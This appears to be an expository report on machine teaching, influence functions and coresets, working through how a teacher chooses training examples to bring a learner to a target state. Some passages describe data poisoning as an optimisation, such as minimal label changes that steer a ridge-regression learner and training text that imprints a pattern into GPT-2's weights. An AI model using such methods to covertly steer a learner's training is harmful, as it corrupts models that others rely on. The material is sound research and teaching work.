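# Machine teaching, influence functions and coresets: choosing training examples that bring a learner to a chosen state

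## How training data sets the state of a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs fit a set of examples. The examples largely determine the resulting model, so someone who wants a particular model can try to get it by choosing the examples rather than setting the parameters directly. Research on machine teaching, influence functions and coresets bears on how to choose them.

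*Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defined machine teaching as the problem of finding an optimal training set, often the smallest one, given a learning algorithm and a target model.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how much a few outliers can distort an estimate. They estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique to modern machine learning, including neural networks.

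A coreset is a small weighted set of examples chosen so that solutions computed on it are provably almost as good for the full dataset as solutions computed on all the data. According to *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning* (Bachem, Lucic and Krause, 2017), researchers first studied coresets in computational geometry. They later built them for clustering, regression and other learning problems.

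In this report, the learner is the model together with its training procedure. The teacher is the person or program that chooses the learner's training examples, and those examples form the teaching set. The target state is the state that the teaching set is meant to produce in the learner by the end of training.

### Fitting a model to examples

A training example is usually an input x paired with the output y that should go with it. *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), illustrates this with a particle detector, where x is the list of energies that the sensors recorded and y is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. A model with parameters θ turns x into a prediction, and a loss function measures how far the prediction is from y. Training adjusts θ to minimize the loss, averaged or summed over the examples.

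The smallest useful case has one parameter. The model predicts y = θx, a straight line through the origin with slope θ, and the data are three examples: (1,2), (2,1) and (2,3). No such line passes through all three points, so the learner has to compromise. It minimises

½Σ(θx − y)² + ½λθ²

The sum adds up the squared errors over the examples. The last term is a regulariser, a penalty that grows with the size of the parameter. It is meant to limit overfitting, where a model fits chance features of its training set and predicts badly on new inputs. Fitting a linear model with squared error and a squared penalty is called ridge regression. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and here λ = 1.

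To find the minimum one needs the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. With a single parameter the gradient is an ordinary slope, Σ(θx − y)x + λθ. At the minimum it is zero, and solving for θ gives

θ = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

For the three examples, Σxy = 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 and Σx² = 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so θ = 10/(9 + 1) = 1. Without the penalty, which shrinks the estimate towards zero, θ would be 10/9, or about 1.11.

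At θ = 1, the three examples contribute −1, +2 and −2 to the gradient and the penalty contributes +1, so the total is zero. A negative contribution means that the loss on that example would fall if θ rose, so (1,2) and (2,3) would fit better with a larger θ, and (2,1) with a smaller one. The trained parameter is the value at which these contributions cancel, so changing the data can move it.

How far the balance shifts depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, including the penalty. It measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. For this learner it is a single number, Σx² + λ = 10. Raising θ from 1 to 2 raises the total loss from 2 to 7, an increase of exactly ½ × 10 × 1² = 5. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. When it is large, even a small change in the parameters raises the loss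 on those points a lot. In ridge regression the Hessian depends on the inputs x and not on the labels y, so relabelling an example doesn't change it.

This learner sums the loss over the examples, whereas many authors average it. Without a penalty, the choice doesn't affect where the minimum lies. If there is a fixed penalty, summing makes it matter less as examples accumulate.

Most models have no closed formula for the best parameters, so training uses gradient descent. It starts from some initial values and repeatedly takes a step against the gradient, with a step size that depends on a number called the learning rate. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves that each step lowers the loss if it is small enough. In the one-parameter example above, a learning rate of 0.05 moves θ from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching 1. With a learning rate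 of 0.2, θ alternates between 0 and 2 and never converges.

Newton's method divides the gradient by the Hessian and reaches 1 in a single step because the loss is quadratic. Duarte and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use it for training, because inverting the Hessian of a model with very many parameters takes too much computation. Practitioners usually use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The order of the examples, as well as their content, can then affect the result.

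Fine-tuning is training that starts from the parameters of an already trained model, usually with far fewer examples than the original training used. For a language model, an example is often an instruction paired with a response. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, summed over the response. The instruction is context and adds no loss of its own.

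### Training as a function, and its inverse

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a paper on predicting the effect of removing training data, expresses a measured result as a function of the training data. Each of n possible examples has a weight, where 0 leaves the example out, 1 includes it normally, and 2 doubles its loss. The list of weights, w, describes a dataset. A learning algorithm A turns w into trained parameters A(w), and a measurement φ turns those parameters into a number of interest, such as the loss on one test question. The combined function is f(w) = φ(A(w)).

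For ridge regression f has a formula, but for a large neural network each evaluation of f requires a complete training run. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that n candidate examples have 2ⁿ subsets. A hundred examples already have more than 10³⁰, which is far too many to try, and realistic datasets are much larger.

Training is a function of the data only when everything else that affects the result is fixed. The same data can produce different models, because training usually begins from random parameters and shuffles the examples. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting point and the order, so that the data weights alone determine the model. Without that step, one can predict only the average outcome over many runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, add that the architecture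 and the training algorithm also change how much a given example matters.

A single example can change a model greatly. Hammoudeh and Lowd fit a least-squares line to points that follow y = 2x, then add one outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2. The new line is nearly perpendicular to the old one and predicts every training point badly. In plain least squares, an outlier that is extreme enough can move the parameters any distance, whether it comes from a measurement error or a teacher chose it deliberately.

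Running the function forwards gives the model that a dataset will produce. Steering by data requires the inverse, which is finding the data that will produce a given model. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes the answer as a preimage, the set of all datasets that the learning algorithm maps to the target. This set may contain many datasets. In the example above, (1,2) on its own gives θ = 2/(1 + 1) = 1, the same parameter as all three examples together. The set may also be empty, for instance when the teacher can use only a fixed stock of examples and no selection from it produces the target.

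The preimage of a target state, meaning the training sets that produce it, also depends on the learner, so a teacher who mistakes one learner for another can miss the target. Suppose the target is a particular slope, and the teacher gives one example exactly on the target line. Zhu and colleagues show that plain least squares then recovers the target, while ridge regression falls short because its penalty shrinks the estimate.

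The word "state" comes from control theory. On the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Machine Teaching* page, Zhu's group treats the learning algorithm as a dynamical system, with the model as its state and the training data as the input that drives it.

Working out how training examples affected a model (the forward problem) does not automatically show which examples would bring it to a chosen state (the inverse problem). *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes this distinction for language models, where the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to show it next.

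A teacher who knows the target parameters often cannot write them into the learner directly. Zhu and colleagues give two examples. An attacker who wants a spam filter to let certain messages through cannot open the filter, but can send it specially designed emails, because the filter keeps training on what arrives. A geologist teaching students to classify rocks can only choose which samples to show them.

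### What the teacher may be aiming for

"Target state" covers three different aims, and a method that suits one may be useless for another.

The strictest target is a given set of parameters. In the one-parameter example, this means a chosen value of θ. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, reached a partial target of this kind in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, through training text alone. They trained it on paraphrased Wikipedia articles so that the changes in one 21-by-21 patch of its output weights, reduced to plus or minus signs, formed a QR code. The target covered only 441 of the model's many millions of weights, and only the direction of each change.

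More often the teacher cares about behaviour, such as whether the model refuses certain requests or labels a certain image correctly. Many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, so the teacher can aim for any of them. The teacher also doesn't need to know the right parameters. Zhu and colleagues describe someone who wants to extract certain information from web pages. This person can recognise correct extractions and supply good examples, but could not write down a model that does the extraction.

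A method needs a numerical measure of the behaviour it targets, and that measure may match the behaviour only roughly. Luo and colleagues wanted language models to decline questions that have no reliable answer, and judged success by the share of these questions that the model declined. That share has no useful gradient, so they instead chose examples using the average log-probability that the model gave to suitable refusals on 300 held-out questions. The two measures are related, but one can rise without the other.

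The remaining aim, which is the aim of coresets, is to match the result of training on the full dataset with fewer examples. The teacher does not choose a particular model in advance, and usually does not know which model full training would produce, because finding it would require the training run that the small set is meant to avoid. Coreset proofs avoid needing this target by controlling the loss for every candidate solution at once. They guarantee a nearly equal loss on the full data, but not necessarily nearly equal parameters.

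With a single parameter, the first two aims are equivalent, because requiring a prediction of 6 at x = 3 is the same as requiring θ = 2. For the three examples above, parity means θ = 1.

### What the teacher may do to the data

The teacher may add examples from a candidate pool, a set of existing examples. Real images or documents have the advantage of resembling what the learner will meet later. However, the teacher can then bring the learner only to states that examples from the pool can produce.

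Reweighting changes how much an example contributes to training without changing the example's content. Deleting an example is equivalent to setting its weight to zero. Influence functions most directly describe the effect of very small changes in weight.

Rewriting changes the content of an example, such as by correcting a label, altering a few pixels, or writing a new response to an old instruction. Koh and Liang represent a rewrite as moving weight from the old version to the new one. The new version does not have to come from an existing pool of examples.

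Finally, the teacher may create new examples. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must give each input the label that the target model would give it, from a lying one, who may give any input any label. Thrush and colleagues generated their Wikipedia paraphrases with a second language model, which they trained by reinforcement learning, giving the highest reward to the paraphrases that did most to produce the desired pattern in GPT-2.

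The choice between reweighting, deleting and rewriting examples can matter as much as the choice of examples. Luo and colleagues tested this on four open-weight language models of roughly one to seven billion parameters. They used influence functions to pick 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order. Doubling the weight of the chosen examples, or deleting them, had weak and unstable effects on how often the models declined unanswerable questions, and sometimes moved the rate in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples raised or lowered the rate as intended.

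Part of that effect is unsurprising, since a response rewritten as a refusal contains the wanted behaviour. But rewriting randomly picked examples in the same way had a much smaller effect. So the selected examples were useful ones to change, even though reweighting could not make use of them. Luo and colleagues also caution that influence functions do not predict the size of a rewrite's effect, because rewriting an example changes its gradient.

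We can work through all of this by hand with the one-parameter learner, which fits y = θx by ridge regression with λ = 1. Training on its existing data, (1,2), (2,1) and (2,3), gives θ = 1. The teacher's target is θ = 2.

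## Machine teaching: designing data for a known learner and a chosen target

The teacher can raise θ from 1 to 2 by adding a single example (x, y) to the three that the learner already has. Training on all four gives

θ = (10 + xy) / (10 + x²)

Setting this equal to 2 and solving for y gives the label that the new example needs:

y = (10 + 2x²) / x

At x = 2 the label is 9, and training on the four examples gives θ = 28/14 = 2. Other inputs also work with the right labels. Replacing (2,9) with (1,12), (5,12) or (10,21) also gives exactly θ = 2.

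We can also write the formula as y = 2x + 10/x, which places the label 10/x above the target line's height of 2x. The 10 is the gradient of the existing loss at θ = 2, where the three old examples contribute 0, 6 and 2 and the penalty contributes 2. The new example has to contribute −10 so that the total gradient is zero and the loss has its minimum at the target.

This calculation requires complete knowledge of the learner: its loss function, its penalty and the data it already has. Basic machine teaching assumes that the teacher knows all of this.

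### One optimisation inside another

Zhu and colleagues write the general problem as

minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(D)

subject to θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

Here D is the teaching set and θ̂ denotes the parameters the learner reaches by training on D. The teaching risk measures how far the trained learner is from what the teacher wants, the teaching cost measures how much effort the teaching set takes, and η is the weight given to the cost. In the simplest version, the risk is the squared distance between θ̂ and the target parameters θ*, and the cost is the number of examples.

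This is a bilevel problem, because the constraint is itself an optimisation. The teacher chooses D at the upper level, and the learner fits its parameters to D at the lower level. To evaluate a proposed teaching set, the teacher must first work out what parameters the learner would reach by training on it.

In the one-parameter example, suppose the penalty applies only to added examples. Adding nothing leaves θ at 1, with a risk of (1 − 2)² = 1 and no penalty. Adding (2,9) reduces the risk to 0 but adds a penalty of η. So if η is above 1, the best teaching set is empty.

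Teaching effort can depend on how hard the examples are to tell apart, as well as on how many there are. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, considers a learner that must find a cut-off on a scale, with white items below it and black items above. If effort is ignored, the best teaching set is one white and one black item, as close together as possible on either side of the cut-off. But a child or a robot with poor eyesight may struggle to tell such similar items apart. If the effort is c divided by the distance between the two items, the best distance is c.

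Choosing η can be hard because risk and cost are rarely measured in the same units. Zhu and colleagues therefore give two constrained forms of the problem. In the first, the teacher minimises the cost while keeping the risk below a tolerance ε. If ε is zero, the teaching must be exact, and when the cost is the number of examples, the minimum cost is the teaching dimension. In the second, the teacher minimises the risk while keeping the cost within a budget B.

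Researchers still use both forms. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) uses the budget form to compute a good set of training data for an example skill, as a guide for novices learning to teach robots. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) deals with a learner that has to use feedback from several environments to infer what to value. The teacher doesn't know the environments where the learner will later operate, so the method solves a constrained problem that covers only the known training environments.

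### Why teach a target that the teacher already has?

A teacher who already has θ* still needs to teach if they cannot copy the parameters into the learner. The geologist and the spam-filter attacker described earlier are in this position because they can change their learners only through examples. When the learner is a person, the lower-level problem becomes a cognitive model of how people learn from examples, so the chosen rock samples will be only as good as that model.

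For the attacker, the problem takes a slightly different form. Deliberately altering training data to change the resulting model is called data poisoning, and Zhu and colleagues write it as

minimise ‖D₀ − D‖ subject to Ψ(A(D))

D₀ is the original training set, D the altered one and A the learning algorithm. Ψ is a condition that the trained model must meet, such as giving a certain label to a certain input. The attacker now minimizes the size of the change to the data, because they want it to go unnoticed.

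The answer depends on how one measures that size. Suppose the condition is θ = 2 and only the labels of the three original examples can change. Then Σxy has to rise from 10 to 20. If size is the Euclidean length of the list of changes, the smallest solution raises the labels by about 1.11, 2.22 and 2.22, in proportion to the inputs. If size is the sum of the absolute changes, those three changes add up to about 5.56, and changing only one label, from (2,1) to (2,6), is a smaller solution with a total of 5.

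Often the teacher knows the desired behaviour but not the parameters θ* that would produce it. The teaching risk can then be the learner's error on a set of test questions, which doesn't involve θ*. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the target is a rule for a game. A board has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond, and the player must pick the most expensive diamond, or the right-most one in a tie. There are 15,624 possible non-empty boards. The learner scores each slot with a weighted sum of two features, the slot's position and the diamond's number of edges.

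Two well-chosen boards, each with the correct move, are enough to teach this learner the whole rule. The teacher specifies only moves, not weights. Many weightings produce the rule and any of them is acceptable, so Bharti and colleagues require only that every weighting consistent with the demonstrations produces the right move on every board.

### The learner as a fixed decoder

Zhu and colleagues compare teaching to sending a coded message. The target model is the message, the teaching set is the code, and the learning algorithm is the decoder. The teacher cannot change the decoder, so must find a teaching set that the learning algorithm will turn into the target.

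Because ridge regression shrinks its estimate, a teacher who uses a single example has to move its label off the target line. With no other data, the gradient at the target is (θ*x − y)x + λθ*, and setting it to zero gives

y = θ*x + λθ*/x

For θ* = 2 and λ = 1, the teacher would give ridge regression the example (1,4) and least squares the example (1,2). If the examples were swapped, least squares would learn 4 and ridge regression would learn 1. The correction to the label depends on λ, so a teacher with the wrong value of λ will miss the target. The correction also shrinks as x grows. At x = 10, ridge regression needs a label of 20.2, only 0.2 more than least squares needs.

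The solution to the running example uses the same correction, but it must offset the three old examples as well as the penalty. The penalty contributes λθ* = 2 of the 10 in 10/x, and the old examples contribute the other 8.

Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, extend the result to ridge regression with any number of parameters. The teaching set is one example with

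x = aθ*, y = (λ + ‖x‖²)/a

where a is any number except zero. The input has to point in the same direction as θ* because the penalty's gradient at the target points that way, and the gradient from a single example always points along its input. For a target of (3,4) with λ = 1 and a = 1, the input is (3,4) and the label is 26, one more than the target model would predict.

The comparison with codes is limited because Zhu's framework assumes that the teacher and learner haven't agreed on a code in advance. If they had, the teacher could write θ* into the digits of a single input and the learner could read it off, which researchers call collusion. In Zhu's framework, the learner trains as it would on any other data, without adjusting for how the examples were chosen.

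A decoder can also make mistakes. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) study learners that sometimes misjudge whether an example fits a hypothesis. They tested GPT-5-nano, a small language model from 2025, with its reasoning set to a minimum. First they measured how often it misjudged whether a given number was divisible by 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17. Then they gave it a number divisible by exactly one of the five and asked which one.

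A learner that makes no mistakes can identify the answer from any choice of number. This model gave a wrong answer less than 10% of the time when the teacher used numbers that the model had judged reliably. A teacher who ignored those error rates could pick numbers that the model got wrong more than half the time, or even every time. The experiment shows that a teacher needs to know the learner's errors as well as its learning rule, but it provides little evidence about fine-tuning because the examples were in the prompt and the model was not trained on them.

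### Honest and lying teachers

The target line gives 4 at x = 2, so the label in (2,9) contradicts the model the teacher wants to teach, and only a lying teacher can use it. Honesty here means giving labels that agree with the target, so an honest teacher with a mistaken target gives mistaken labels. Zhu and colleagues note that lying may raise ethical questions when the learner is a student.

An honest teacher can add only points of the form (x, 2x), which gives

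θ = (10 + 2x²) / (10 + x²)

This is always less than 2. The shortfall is 10/(10 + x²), so (2,4) brings θ to about 1.29 and (10,20) to about 1.91. To get within 0.01 of the target with one example, the honest teacher needs an input of at least about 31.5. If inputs can't exceed 2, the honest teacher needs 248 copies of (2,4) to get that close. The lying teacher can hit the target exactly with one example.

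The teacher can also choose how far the false label is from the target line. The label in (2,9) is 5 above the line, while the label in (10,21) is only 1 above it, but an input of 10 looks odd beside inputs of 1 and 2. A teacher who wants the example to look natural needs a teaching cost that penalizes both large label errors and unusual inputs.

### Choosing from a pool

So far the teacher has been free to make up examples. This is called constructive teaching, and the examples can look like nonsense to a person. In pool-based teaching, the teacher has to choose examples from a candidate pool. The two can be combined, for example by cropping or rotating images from a pool.

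When the teacher must choose from a pool of examples, it has to find a combination that brings the learner to the target. Suppose the teacher of the one-parameter learner can add only examples from the pool (1,5), (1,6), (2,7) and (2,8). The learner reaches θ = 2 exactly when the values of x(y − 2x) for the chosen examples add up to 10. These values are 3, 4, 6 and 8, in that order. Only 4 and 6 add up to 10, so the teacher has to pick (1,6) and (2,7), which gives θ = 30/15 = 2.

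Finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total is called the subset sum problem, and it is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method that works in all cases. In practice, subset sum is easy for lists of small whole numbers, and the hard cases involve very large or very precise numbers.

Other teaching problems contain set cover, which is also NP-hard. Given a collection of sets, the task is to find the fewest that together include every item. In teaching, each example rules out some wrong hypotheses, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that rule out all of them. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, used set cover to prove that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of images that teaches online workers to classify animals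 within a given error. Bharti and colleagues proved the same for their game-playing learner, even though the teacher knows everything about it.

Keeping the teaching set small makes it easier to find, but only up to a point, because a pool of 1,000 examples has more than eight trillion subsets of five. For learners that choose from a finite list of hypotheses, Telle and colleagues show that the exponent in the running time of finding a teaching set must grow with the set's size, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

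They also proved a stronger bound for finding the smallest teaching set. Trying every subset of m candidates takes time that grows as 2ᵐ, and they showed that no algorithm can be fundamentally faster if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis says that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it five months later, so the proof no longer establishes the bound. The NP-hardness results still hold because they don't depend on the hypothesis.

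The refutation doesn't give teachers a faster method either. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in the same month with its own algorithm. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Ways of finding a teaching set

For a few learners, such as ridge regression, the answer is a formula. When there is no formula, the teacher can often replace the learner's training with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations that hold at its minimum. In the simplest case, the only condition is that the gradient of the training loss is zero. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) explains that this substitution turns the two-level problem into an ordinary one-level problem.

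In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), Mei and Zhu use these conditions to improve a teaching set step by step. The conditions define the trained parameters implicitly as a function of the data, so the teacher can calculate how the parameters would respond to a small change in an example. In the running example, the teacher starts with the honest point (2,4), which gives θ = 9/7. Raising its label by 1 raises θ by x divided by the new Hessian, which is 2/14, or 1/7. The gap to the target is 5/7, so the label has to rise by 5, to 9.

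One step is enough here because θ depends linearly on y. In most models, the rate at which θ changes with y varies as y changes, so the teacher has to take many small steps. The conditions are most useful when the training loss has a single minimum. A neural network's loss can have zero gradient at many settings of the parameters, and the conditions alone don't determine which one training will reach.

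Zhu and colleagues suggest integer programming when the teaching set is small. Each candidate example gets a variable that is 1 if the teacher uses it and 0 if not, and a general-purpose solver searches for the best combination. For the pool above, the solver would minimise b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ subject to 3b₁ + 4b₂ + 6b₃ + 8b₄ = 10. Solvers can skip many combinations, but in bad cases they still take exponential time.

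Greedy search is much faster. It adds whichever example helps most at each step and never removes one. On the same pool, however, it misses the pair that gives exactly θ = 2. It starts with (2,8), which brings θ to 1.86, then adds (1,5), which brings it to 2.07, and stops because any further example would make the result worse.

Greedy search has guarantees for problems that resemble set cover, where an extra example can't undo the progress made with earlier ones. These guarantees usually require submodularity, meaning that an example adds less the more examples the teacher has already chosen. Singla and colleagues wanted to maximise the expected reduction in the workers' errors, but this was hard to optimise directly, so they used a related submodular quantity instead. In their model, a worker keeps a hypothesis until an example contradicts it, then switches at random to another, favouring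 those that fit the earlier examples.

Their guarantee is fairly loose. If the worker initially gives the correct hypothesis a probability of 10% and the teacher will accept an error of 10%, greedy search needs at most about 4.6 times as many examples as the smallest set that gets the error down to 0.5%. Bharti and colleagues prove a tighter bound for the game-playing learner. The greedy teaching set is at most log(|A| − 1) times as large as the smallest one, where |A| is the number of available actions.

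### Teaching a Bayesian learner

A Bayesian learner's state is a probability distribution over all possible parameters, where the learners above end with a single estimate or a set of acceptable ones. It starts with a distribution called the prior. Training multiplies the prior by the probability of the data under each possible setting of the parameters, and rescales the result to give a new distribution, the posterior. The teacher wants the posterior to be as high as possible at θ*. Zhu therefore minimises

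−log p(θ* | D) + effort(D)

where p(θ* | D) is the posterior at the target and effort(D) is the teaching cost.

Suppose the learner has to estimate the mean of a bell curve whose variance σ² it already knows. Its prior for the mean is another bell curve, centred on μ₀ with variance σ₀². If the target mean is μ*, the best n examples add up to

nμ* + (σ²/σ₀²)(μ* − μ₀)

The extra term makes the examples' average overshoot the target, on the side away from the prior mean. With μ₀ = 0, both variances equal to 1 and a target of 2, four examples should add up to 10. If each is 2.5, the learner's posterior is centred on 10/5 = 2. The ridge regression estimate is the peak of the posterior for a prior centred on zero, so the correction to its label is also an overshoot.

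If each example adds a penalty of c, the best number of examples is 1/(2c) − σ²/σ₀², rounded to a whole number. In this case, that number is four when c is 0.1 and zero once c reaches 0.5. A learner with a very narrow prior changes its estimate so little that teaching it isn't worth the effort.

Zhu's general method applies to the exponential family, a large class of distributions for which the data affect the posterior only through the number of examples and a few totals. The method first finds the best number and totals, temporarily allowing fractional numbers of examples so that the problem is convex and therefore relatively easy. It then rounds the number and looks for actual examples that produce those totals. For instance, three examples with a sum of 3 and a sum of squares of 5 could be 0, 1 and 2. The rounding and the search are both approximate, so the result may not be optimal.

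In one test the learner had to learn the probabilities of three categories. The target was 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, but the learner's prior was equivalent to having already seen the categories 6, 3 and 1 times. With no penalty on the number of examples, the method used more than 3,000 to outweigh the prior. With a penalty of 0.3 per example, it used ten, split 0, 2 and 8. This set scored 2.65, where lower is better, while a set split 1, 3 and 6, which matches the target proportions exactly, scored 4.51. The matching set did worse because, once the prior counts are added, the learner would put the third category at only 35%, compared with 45% after the method's set. Random sets of ten drawn from the target distribution did even worse, averaging 4.97 over 100,000 simulations.

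To compensate for a learner's prior, the teacher must know what the prior is. Zhu calls this a strong assumption and suggests that future teachers could test the learner to estimate its state.

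## How few examples can be enough

A lying teacher needed one example to bring the one-parameter learner to its target, while an honest teacher limited to small inputs needed 248 to get close. Learning theorists usually study such counts in a simpler setting, where the teacher is honest and the target is a concept, a rule that labels every possible input 0 or 1. The learner starts with a list of candidate concepts, called the concept class.

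A set of correctly labelled examples teaches a concept if no other concept in the class fits them all. The teaching dimension, which Goldman and Kearns introduced in 1995, is the smallest number of examples that can teach the hardest concept in the class.

Suppose at most one of 100 boxes holds a prize. A teacher can teach "the prize is in box 17" by opening only that box, but has to open all 100 to teach "there is no prize", because 99 empty boxes still leave two possibilities. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, although every concept except "there is no prize" needs only one example.

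### Random, queried and taught examples

Zhu and colleagues compare three ways of learning a threshold between 0 and 1. Inputs below the threshold have label 0 and the rest have label 1. The learner has to get within 0.001 of the true threshold.

With n random inputs, the gap around the threshold is about 1/n wide, so the learner needs roughly 1,000 of them to narrow it to 0.001. A learner that chooses its own inputs and asks for their labels can halve the gap each time, so it needs about 10 queries. A teacher needs two examples, one on each side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, the teacher can show 0.2995 with the label 0 and 0.3005 with the label 1. To narrow the gap to one millionth, the learner would need about a million random examples, 20 queries, or two examples from a teacher.

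The comparison favours the teacher, who already knows the threshold that the other two methods have to find. Two examples also can't determine a threshold exactly on a continuous scale, because infinitely many thresholds fit between them. If inputs come only in steps of 0.001, two neighbouring inputs on either side of the threshold determine every label, so the teaching dimension is 2.

The number of random examples a learner needs depends on how varied the class is, and the usual measure of this is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if its concepts can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. They shatter any single input but no pair, because no threshold labels the lower input 1 and the higher one 0. In *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*,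 Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put the number of random examples that the best learner needs at the order of d/ε, where d is the VC dimension and ε the permitted error.

*Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) notes that the teaching dimension can be arbitrarily larger or smaller than the VC dimension. The boxes have a teaching dimension of 100 but a VC dimension of 1, because no two of them can both hold the prize. For a case where the teaching dimension is smaller, take 1,024 concepts that label ten inputs in every possible way, and give each concept one extra input that it alone labels 1. The VC dimension is 10, but any of the concepts can be taught with one example, its extra input labeled 1.

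### What the learner's own rule contributes

Most real learners settle on one answer even when many fit the data, and a teacher who knows how they choose can use fewer examples. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two kinds of points with a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, and picks the one that leaves the widest gap on both sides. Zhu and colleagues show that two points with opposite labels are enough to teach it any hyperplane, if they are placed so that the hyperplane cuts the segment between them in half at a right angle. To teach the line x + y = 2, for example, the teacher can show (0,0) and (2,2) with opposite labels.

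The VC dimension of hyperplanes is d + 1, which is 1,001 in 1,000 dimensions, yet two examples are enough to teach an SVM. Two are not enough for every learner that uses hyperplanes. A learner that could choose any line separating (0,0) from (2,2) might choose a vertical or horizontal one.

A learner that fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, in d dimensions by computing the mean and covariance of its data needs d + 1 points, because d points would have no spread in at least one direction. The points form the corners of a triangle in two dimensions or a tetrahedron in three, centred on the target mean and scaled to give the target covariance. In one dimension, the points 4 and 6 teach a mean of 5 and a variance of 2. In ten dimensions, eleven points are enough, although the mean and covariance consist of 65 separate numbers. Each point has ten coordinates, though, so a few examples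 can still carry a lot of information.

Liu and Zhu, whose single-example solution for ridge regression appeared above, also calculated how many examples linear classifiers need. Take an SVM with one parameter θ, labels y of +1 or −1, a loss of max(0, 1 − yθx) on each example and the penalty ½λθ². At the target θ*, the examples' loss gradients must cancel the penalty's gradient, λθ*. Multiplying by θ* shows that the examples must contribute a total of λθ*². Each can contribute at most 1, because its loss gradient is zero once yθ*x exceeds 1. The teacher therefore needs at least λθ*² examples, rounded up to a whole number.

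For θ* = 2 and λ = 1, the teacher needs four examples, and four copies of the input 0.5 with the label +1 are enough. No three examples can bring θ above √3, or about 1.73. In logistic regression, which uses a smoother loss, each example contributes at most about 0.28 toward the required λθ*² = 4, so the teacher needs 15. Ridge regression needs only one example because the teacher can make its label as large as necessary, while a classifier accepts only two labels. With several parameters, the squared length of the target replaces θ*².

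The strength of the penalty matters less if the teacher cares only about the learner's behaviour. For a boundary through the origin, one example in the direction of the target parameters gives either classifier the right boundary, even if the learned parameters are too small.

### Collusion

The prearranged codes described earlier would make counting examples pointless. Suppose the teacher and learner agree on a numbering of 1,000 concepts and 1,000 inputs. The teacher can then show input 412 to mean concept 412, so one example is always enough and its label doesn't matter.

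Goldman and Mathias proposed a test in 1996 that rules this out. A learner that identifies a concept from some examples must still identify it after seeing any further examples labelled correctly for that concept. The code fails this test because a learner that receives inputs 412 and 87 together can't tell which concept the teacher meant.

Recursive teaching passes the test and still needs fewer examples than the basic model. The teacher first finds the concepts that are easiest to teach, sets them aside, and then looks for the easiest among those that remain. The examples for each concept only have to distinguish it from the remaining ones. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any concept needs under the best such plan. For the boxes it is 1, because the 100 concepts with a prize are taught first, with one example each, and "no prize" is then the only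 concept left and needs no examples.

The learner in this plan has a preference among concepts, since it assumes there is no prize until it sees one. In preference-based teaching, the learner and teacher share an order over all concepts, and the learner picks the highest-ranking concept that fits the examples. The examples then only have to rule out concepts that rank above the target. Further correct examples never rule out the target, so the learner's answer stays the same. For a finite class, reversing a recursive teaching plan gives such an order.

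The widest-gap rule of an SVM works much like such a preference, except that the teacher has no say in it.

No method that teaches with a single batch of examples and passes the Goldman–Mathias test for collusion needs fewer examples than no-clash teaching. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) defines no-clash teaching by requiring that, for any two concepts, the combined examples for both rule out at least one of them. Otherwise, a learner that saw the combined examples would have to answer with both concepts. The no-clash teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples per concept that meets this condition.

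### A ring of five points

These measures differ on a class that Manfred Warmuth found. It has five points arranged in a ring and ten concepts, each of which labels as 1 either two neighbouring points or two neighbouring points and the point opposite them. The VC dimension is 2, but two labelled points are never enough to identify a concept, so every concept needs three examples. Recursive teaching starts with the concepts that need the fewest examples, so it needs three too.

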